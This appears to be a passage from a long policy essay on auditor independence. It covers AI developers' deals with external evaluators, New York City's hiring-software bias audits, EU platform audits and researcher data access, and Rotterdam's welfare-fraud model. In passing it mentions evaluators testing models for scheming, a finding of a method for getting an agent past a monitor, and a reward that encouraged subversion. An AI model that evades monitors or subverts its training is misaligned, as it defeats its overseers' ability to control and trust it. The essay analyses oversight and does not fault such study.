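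Inspections have a better record. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the US audit regulator could inspect with those in countries that kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail. But auditors can undermine inspections by finding out what the inspectors will look at. KPMG hired people from the regulator, obtained the regulator's confidential lists of upcoming inspections and altered some of its own earlier audit work. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

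Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues describe a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign agencies to rate certain securities, much as Gujarat now assigns auditors. The final law only required a study, and the SEC never set up the board. It is hard to say how well assignment would work in finance, because issuers kept their choice of agency.

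### Accenture and the White House accord

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking new models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

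Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and products the two companies would develop together for banks, hospitals and governments. Amodei called it Anthropic's largest deployment ever. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be damaging a product their colleagues sell.

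The people who write a report usually work for one office or team, and that team may depend on a client that the whole company could easily do without. Enron supplied less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and Andersen still approved its accounts. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but a team within it might still depend on that business.

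Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company is paying Accenture directly but said the money should come from a pool or from government. Neither source of funding exists yet, so the alternative was to wait. This is a decent argument for paying an evaluator directly for now, but it doesn't explain why the first evaluator had to be a major business partner.

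Evaluators that refuse a fee can also depend on a developer, because access can matter as much as money to a research group whose reputation rests on studying unreleased models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, apart from computing power, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent. The two plan to start a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled. OpenAI will therefore have seen the first report before it finally decides how much access to give for the second.

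Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but other evaluators may hope to receive one.

More companies will soon be choosing auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September, and in early December they each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

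The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, which left companies four weeks to find an auditor and sign a contract. A company with so little time will probably hire a firm it already works with. The accord could still do some good, because Meta and Nvidia have had less outside scrutiny than OpenAI. But the deadline is only for hiring an auditor, so a company can meet it before the auditor has examined anything.

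### Who can change the report?

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) contains extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication, which the company said it used to check confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offered to pay all testers, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

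The contract defined confidential information broadly, covering its own terms and the testers' work, including anything they discovered by using an unreleased model. If a tester found a fault so serious that OpenAI decided not to release the model, OpenAI could keep the finding secret. Another extract ended most confidentiality duties after two years but protected trade secrets for as long as they remained secret.

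In September 2026 Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. According to Stan's summary of the report, the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

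Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and signs off on reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. A new firm usually depends heavily on its first big client and has little reputation to lose, so Anthropic has the most control over a report when the other protections for the auditor's independence are weakest. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports.

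| Arrangement | What the company can do to a report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers in 2025 | Refuse written approval | Only what OpenAI approves |
| Firms new to Anthropic | Review the report and sign it off | Depends on the agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request cuts of non-public information | Whether cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Request cuts of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

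Apollo's terms are clearly better than those of 2025, but they include an unusual restriction. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning about a training run, Apollo has to find the warning in a document or ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

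This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer might be wrong or joking. But facts that people mention only in conversation are often ones nobody wanted to write down. Apollo could reduce this problem by asking early for documents that would confirm what it hears. That will be difficult if OpenAI keeps Apollo's access as narrow as Apollo says it is.

### Would narrower rules protect the companies?

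The companies have good reasons to want some control over the report. An embedded evaluator may learn how a developer trained its best model, which a rival would pay a great deal to know. Some findings, such as a working method for getting an agent past a monitor, could also help attackers. Both problems have narrower solutions than letting the company approve the whole report.

**Trade secrets.** An evaluator can usually publish a conclusion without revealing the secret behind it. If Apollo found that one of OpenAI's rewards had encouraged subversion, it could say so and leave out the formula. This is harder when the evidence is itself a trade secret. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information about a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Somebody outside the company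 should settle these arguments, but Transluce can appeal no further than the OpenAI Foundation's board.

**Staff moving to rivals.** Reuters reports discussion of having company employees watch evaluators at work and of barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. An observer would discourage staff from speaking frankly. A ban that covered whole organisations would prevent comparisons like METR's spring pilot, which included four companies. The companies could instead bar individual evaluators from working at two developers at once and from taking a job with any developer for a year afterwards. If the job ban included the developer they had evaluated, it would also reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

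Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Evaluators who find dangerous information about an AI system could do the same, and permanently withhold only the details that would still help an attacker after the fix.

OpenAI also wants to check reports for accuracy. A company's response to a draft can improve it, as happened in METR's Hugging Face inquiry, but the company only needs to read and comment on the draft to help correct mistakes. If the evaluator disagrees with a comment, the company can publish its reply beside the report.

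### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions | No other significant business between evaluator and developer, and limits on cuts | The developer still chooses the evaluator |
| Pooled funding | A developer can't punish a harsh report by withholding the fee | The developer may still choose and edit |
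| Assignment by a public body | A developer can't look for a lenient evaluator | The public body may have its own interests |
| Accreditation | Fewer incompetent evaluators | Competent ones still have reasons to please a client |
| A duty to disclose cuts | Readers know that something is missing | Readers don't know what it is |

AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. Its conditions rule out evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, which Accenture plainly has. They would also limit cuts in evaluators' reports to a fixed period and a short list of reasons, such as privacy and security, and let evaluators speak directly to the company's board. Evaluators would have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and enough secure funding to keep operating after an unflattering report. These are good contract terms,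 but nobody can enforce them unless a developer agrees to them or a legislature makes them law.

The funding condition is probably the hardest to meet while a single developer pays. A pooled fund would solve this only if the developers couldn't vote to shrink it after a bad year. US listed companies already pay a compulsory fee to support the body that inspects their auditors, and a similar fee on AI developers could fund evaluations.

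Having a public body assign the auditor addresses a bias that the other remedies mostly leave in place. With the five honest audit firms, a random draw would raise the average reported rate from 7.7% back to 10%, even if the lender still paid the fee. Perhaps only three or four organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, so the draw would often be small, and the public body would have to exclude any with a conflict of interest. It could let a developer object to an evaluator for a stated reason, but not ask for a different evaluator without giving a reason. An agency that buys AI models shouldn't run the draw.

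Accreditation alone is the weakest remedy on the list. Gujarat's auditors already had to be certified when 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. A certificate would mean more if the accrediting body repeated some of each evaluator's tests and withdrew certification from those whose results it couldn't reproduce.

A duty to disclose cuts is easy to meet, but how much it helps depends on what readers are told about the cuts. Suppose 30 of 100 audits find a serious fault, and developers cut the finding from 24 of those reports. They also cut legitimate secrets from 28 of the other 70. Without any disclosure, readers see 94 reports that mention no serious fault, and about a quarter of them (24) are missing a finding. If every report must state whether the developer cut anything, readers can trust the 42 with no cuts. But another 52 have cuts and mention no serious fault,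 and readers can't tell which 24 of those are missing a finding. They could tell if the evaluator were also free to say whether the cuts changed its conclusions, as Apollo and Transluce are.

The six companies in the White House accord could write this freedom and most of the minimum conditions into the contracts they sign in December. Compulsory fees and public assignment would need legislation.

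### What evaluators have to gain

Many of the people who want more auditing would earn money or influence from it. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, all in a personal capacity, include the chief executives of Transluce and the testing company Vals AI, and a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The letter calls for several evaluators at every leading developer, which would create work for such organisations. Its rule against other commercial business would protect independence and also exclude Accenture, a much larger competitor. Apollo Research argues that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators, and it advertises its product, Watcher, on the same website.

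These interests leave evaluators poorly placed to judge how much evaluation is enough, but they don't make the arguments wrong. The letter also asks developers to give independent researchers broader access, which would bring embedded evaluators more competition. A legislature considering compulsory audits should ask what each past audit cost and how many serious faults it found that the developer didn't already know about. METR's three-week assessment at Anthropic would do well by that measure. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend at least $2 billion between them, so their programme would have to find far more faults to do as well.

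## What existing algorithmic audit laws have achieved

New York City has required audits of certain hiring software since July 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. An audit law can fail if it doesn't cover the system, the auditor sees too little, the company doesn't publish the findings, or nobody has to act on them. Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that other people have to use.

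### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

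The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If 400 men and 300 women apply for a job and the software advances 200 of the men (50%) and 126 of the women (42%), the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants a closer look, so this employer would pass. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish it and keep using the software.

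If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide large differences. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

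### 18 reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so it doesn't follow that about 95% of them broke it. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use identical software and disagree about whether the law covers it. If a similar law covered loans, Dana Reyes's lender could say that employee u-305 makes the decisions and leave its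 agent unaudited.

An employer with no report on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that its software isn't covered. It might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit it has chosen to keep private. It might also have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students missed. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

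The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such software, but only 6% if 300 did. When the researchers and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad results. The maximum daily fines for one violation add up to $547,500 over a year. If the city had a 1% chance of imposing that fine, not publishing would cost the employer about $5,500 on average. If publishing a bad ratio added a 2% chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case, it would cost $20,000 on average. These probabilities are invented, but Wright and colleagues think lawyers may well be giving employers advice based on this kind of comparison. Before the students began their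 search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The tools in the published reports therefore probably score better than the market as a whole. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for the other study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level.

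### What the auditors could see

Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so in practice the auditor has to negotiate. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well, and found that the software's vendor was often the main obstacle. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data, and confidentiality agreements between the two can block the auditor's access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit needed.

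Even with full access to the vendor's records, auditors often can't tell applicants' sex or race, because many applicants don't state it and some employers don't ask. The rules forbid auditors to guess, but interviewees said some still infer sex or race from names. One client with no data on sex assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the published audits. It covers the 116 audits, in 44 reports, that the researchers could find up to early November 2024, and 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants.

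To see how much this matters, return to the 400 men and 300 women, and suppose another 100 applicants left the question about sex blank. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the widest range that the gaps allow. If *s* women out of *n* advanced and *x* applicants are unknown, the true selection rate for women lies between:

$$\frac{s}{n + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s + x}{n + x}$$

If all 100 missing applicants were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 126 ÷ 400 = 31.5% and the impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to 0.63. If all 100 were women and all advanced, women would have done better than men. When the researchers repeated this calculation for the real audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest,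 the figure would be 28%, still far too high for a reported ratio above 0.8 to be reassuring.

Some audits barely tested the software. The law allows invented "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers can also pool data with other users of the same software, so an employer's report may contain little or nothing about its own applicants.

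Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, while the earlier study found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Most of the difference could come from counting audits rather than individual ratios. The earlier study had about 30 ratios per report. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 of them would have a 50% chance of containing at least one. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially for a small group, where a few applicants can change the result.

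One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits got clients to document in one place how their systems work and to discuss the risks. Another called the law "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that was bound to turn out badly. The researchers concluded that the law had failed to protect job applicants, and auditors who found bias could not make anyone fix it.

### A regulator that missed the faults in front of it

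The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She described an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, published in December 2025. The department had examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Since both teams had the same documents, better access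 wouldn't have helped the department. It didn't use its formal workbook for these checks or consult the city technology office that could have advised it.

The Comptroller's staff also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department received only two complaints in two years (Hoodline, 2026). Lost calls can't fully explain this, because even if real callers fared as badly as the testers, two complaints would mean only about eight attempts in a city with millions of workers. A more likely reason is that applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and those who do can't tell whether the law covers it.

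The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their software. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the mayor has also given the department more money, staff and technical expertise. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A bill before the City Council would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI, and the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* requires research into how such tools affect employees.

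These changes could fix the poor checking fairly quickly. They don't change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves, but a more active department could narrow that gap by asking large employers what software they use. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale, so employers might find it harder not to answer.

Nobody knows whether New York City's law on AI hiring tools has reduced discrimination. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that the law has led some employers to stop using the tools, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them everywhere except New York. Dropping the tools helps applicants only if the people who do the screening instead are less biased, and no law requires employers to measure whether they are.

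### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of not knowing who is covered. The European Commission publishes a list of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) notes that auditors check whether a platform is applying its content moderation policies. The audits also cover other duties, including those on advertising, access for researchers and managing risks to the public.

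On paper, auditors have strong rights of access. The platform must let them see all relevant data and enter its premises, and must answer their questions. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is either of the last two, they recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The Commission gets the full report. Within about three months, the public gets a version from which the platform can remove confidential information.

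Platforms published the first reports in late November 2024 and a second round a year later. Many of the first reports ended in a negative opinion, but that was less alarming than it sounds, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks 80 duties and a platform has a 98% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all of them is:

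$$0.98^{80} \approx 20\%$$

A platform that meets nearly all its duties would therefore usually get the same overall result as one that ignores half of them. To tell them apart, readers have to read the conclusions on individual duties, which can take hundreds of pages.

The auditors, most of them large accounting and consulting firms, also had trouble with vague rules. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but doesn't say how many hours that is. In several reports, the auditor used the platform's own definition. If a platform defines timely as 72 hours and answers 97% of complaints by then, it can pass even if half of complainants waited more than two days. If the result improves the next year, the platform may have become faster or chosen an easier definition.

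Some auditors, including EY in its first audits of Meta's platforms, declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The Act lets auditors leave a question open if they explain why, and an accounting firm has good reason not to contradict a regulator in the middle of a case. As a result, the reports contained the least information about the practices that most worried the Commission.

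The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same pressure to please the client as in Gujarat's old system. The Act includes some safeguards, but not repeat checks by a second auditor. For a year before and a year after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

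It is hard to trace any penalty to an audit. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, eleven months before the public could read the first audit reports. Its cases against TikTok and Meta over researchers' access also began before then. The audits may still help, since platforms have to write down how they will fix each problem and the next auditor can check whether they did. The Commission can also use the full reports to decide what to ask for next, but outsiders can't tell from the published versions how often it does.

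### Letting researchers ask their own questions

Article 40 of the same Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. They can ask a platform directly for information that is already public, such as posts and the number of views. For internal data, such as records of what a recommendation system showed people, they have to apply through a national regulator. That second route opened on 29 October 2025, three years after the Act became law, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules for it. It works as follows:

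1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For Meta, Google, TikTok and X, that is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which gives an opinion and passes the application on.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work and can keep the data secure. The researcher must need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, and must promise to publish the results free of charge.
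3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request that says what data to provide and by when.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to answer the question.
5. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the objection.

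Under this design, the platform can present its case but can't block access, and an official rather than the company decides who counts as a genuine researcher. The regulator can also require researchers to work in a secure environment to protect sensitive data.

The process can take months, because the regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the request. A researcher who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for that decision, and until late March if the platform objected. The platform then needs time to prepare the data. Such a delay may be acceptable for a study of how TikTok's recommendations affect teenagers, but it is too long for a study of false rumours in the last week of an election campaign, unless the researcher applied months earlier and guessed what data would matter.

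The route also excludes many people who investigate platforms, including companies and journalists who have no research post. Someone studying whether a platform treats one group of advertisers unfairly would have to explain why that is a risk to society as a whole.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Part of the decision concerned the simpler route for researchers to access data, which covers public data. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public posts independently, for example by scraping. The Commission also found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other breaches were the design of the blue checkmark, which X sold without properly verifying users, and a poor public archive of advertisements.

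The case shows that a right of access can be enforced. The Commission punished a platform for obstructing researchers, and it did not have to prove that anything in the hidden data was harmful. New York's department has no comparable rule to use against an employer that keeps its audit private by declaring itself exempt.

But the investigation took almost two years. The June 2024 European Parliament elections took place during that time, and researchers who couldn't collect posts then may never be able to reconstruct what voters saw, because users delete posts and platforms remove accounts. The decision then gave X another 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its researcher access. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data, so the problem wasn't limited to one hostile company.

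### Rotterdam's welfare model

Journalists once got much deeper access to a public body's model without an audit law. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model gave each person a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, and investigators could question those with the highest scores about their bank accounts and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and the data behind it through freedom of information requests and published its analysis with WIRED in March 2023.

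The journalists could run the model themselves, so they changed one detail about an invented person at a time and recorded how the fraud score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and not speaking Dutch well all tended to raise it. The journalists also had the list of inputs, some of which were caseworkers' subjective opinions of people, including comments on their appearance. An auditor who could only submit test cases would have noticed the difference between men and women, but would have needed the list of inputs to learn that the city was using caseworkers' opinions in the score.

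The journalists' work did not cause Rotterdam to suspend the system, because the city had already done so in 2021 after auditors criticised it. The journalists explained to the public what the system had done and gave other cities a detailed warning. They also relied on Rotterdam being unusually cooperative. Freedom of information laws usually apply only to public bodies, so nobody could use one to get the scoring program of Reyes's lender.

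Another Dutch case had a clearer outcome. The student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to check for wrongly claiming a grant meant for people living away from their parents. After investigations found that the profile singled out students with a migration background, the education minister apologised in 2024, and the government set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which describes an audit of the system, warns that laws don't always require audit reports to be public, which makes it harder for other auditors to learn from them. In the DUO case there was publication, an official finding and a government willing to pay, and the people affected got money back. No audit published in New York is known to have led to compensation for a job applicant.

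### Which link failed

| | New York's hiring law | EU platform audits | EU researcher access | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers that accept that the law applies | Platforms on a public list | The same platforms | One city that answered a request |
| What outsiders see | Whatever data the employer and vendor supply | Data, premises and staff | The data named in an approved request | The model and the data behind it |
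| What the public sees | A summary, if the employer posts one | A report with parts removed | The researcher's findings | A detailed analysis |
| Who has to act | Nobody, however bad the result | The platform, which must fix a problem or explain itself | The platform, which must provide the data | Nobody, though voters can object |
| What changed | Some employers dropped the software | Platforms write yearly plans for repairs | The Commission fined X | The city had already stopped |

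Limited access seriously hindered New York's auditors, who often lacked data on applicants' race and sex, and researchers in Europe until late 2025. But better access alone would have achieved little in New York. Suppose 100 employers use seriously biased software, and 30 of them accept that the law applies to them. Suppose also that auditors, with the data they have now, find the bias at 15 of those 30, that ten of the 15 publish the result, and that the city acts on one.

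| Change to the law | Biased tools fixed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Auditors get perfect data | 2 |
| Employers must fix what an audit finds | 15 |
| The same, and every employer must register its hiring software for audit | 50 |
| All three | 100 |

The numbers are invented, and the last three rows assume that employers obey. But the order would be the same under most reasonable assumptions, because perfect data has no effect on the 70 employers that never have an audit and doesn't make the other 30 act on the result.

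A duty to fix bias would also give employers more reason to say the law doesn't apply, choose convenient data or look for a lenient auditor, because a low ratio would cost them money. Such a duty would therefore need to come with a register of audits and some protection against employers picking their own auditors. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, with old audits kept. Some employers now replace last year's report with the new one at the same web address, so nobody can check whether the software has improved.

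The EU's platform audits have nearly the opposite weakness. They lack an agreed standard to measure against, even though the law clearly defines who is covered, auditors can see a great deal and a regulator that can impose large fines reads the results. The Commission could supply a standard without new legislation, for example by publishing how many hours a platform has to answer a complaint. Auditors would then have less reason to use the platform's own definition, and reports on different platforms would be comparable.

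Enforcement failed in different ways in the two places. New York's department overlooked problems in public documents. Training and more staff could fix that. The Commission found the problem at X but took two years to reach a decision, partly because a company facing a large fine has a right to see the evidence and answer it. For time-sensitive research, an interim order to provide the data while the case continues would help more than a larger fine at the end. The Act already lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases where users are at risk of serious damage.
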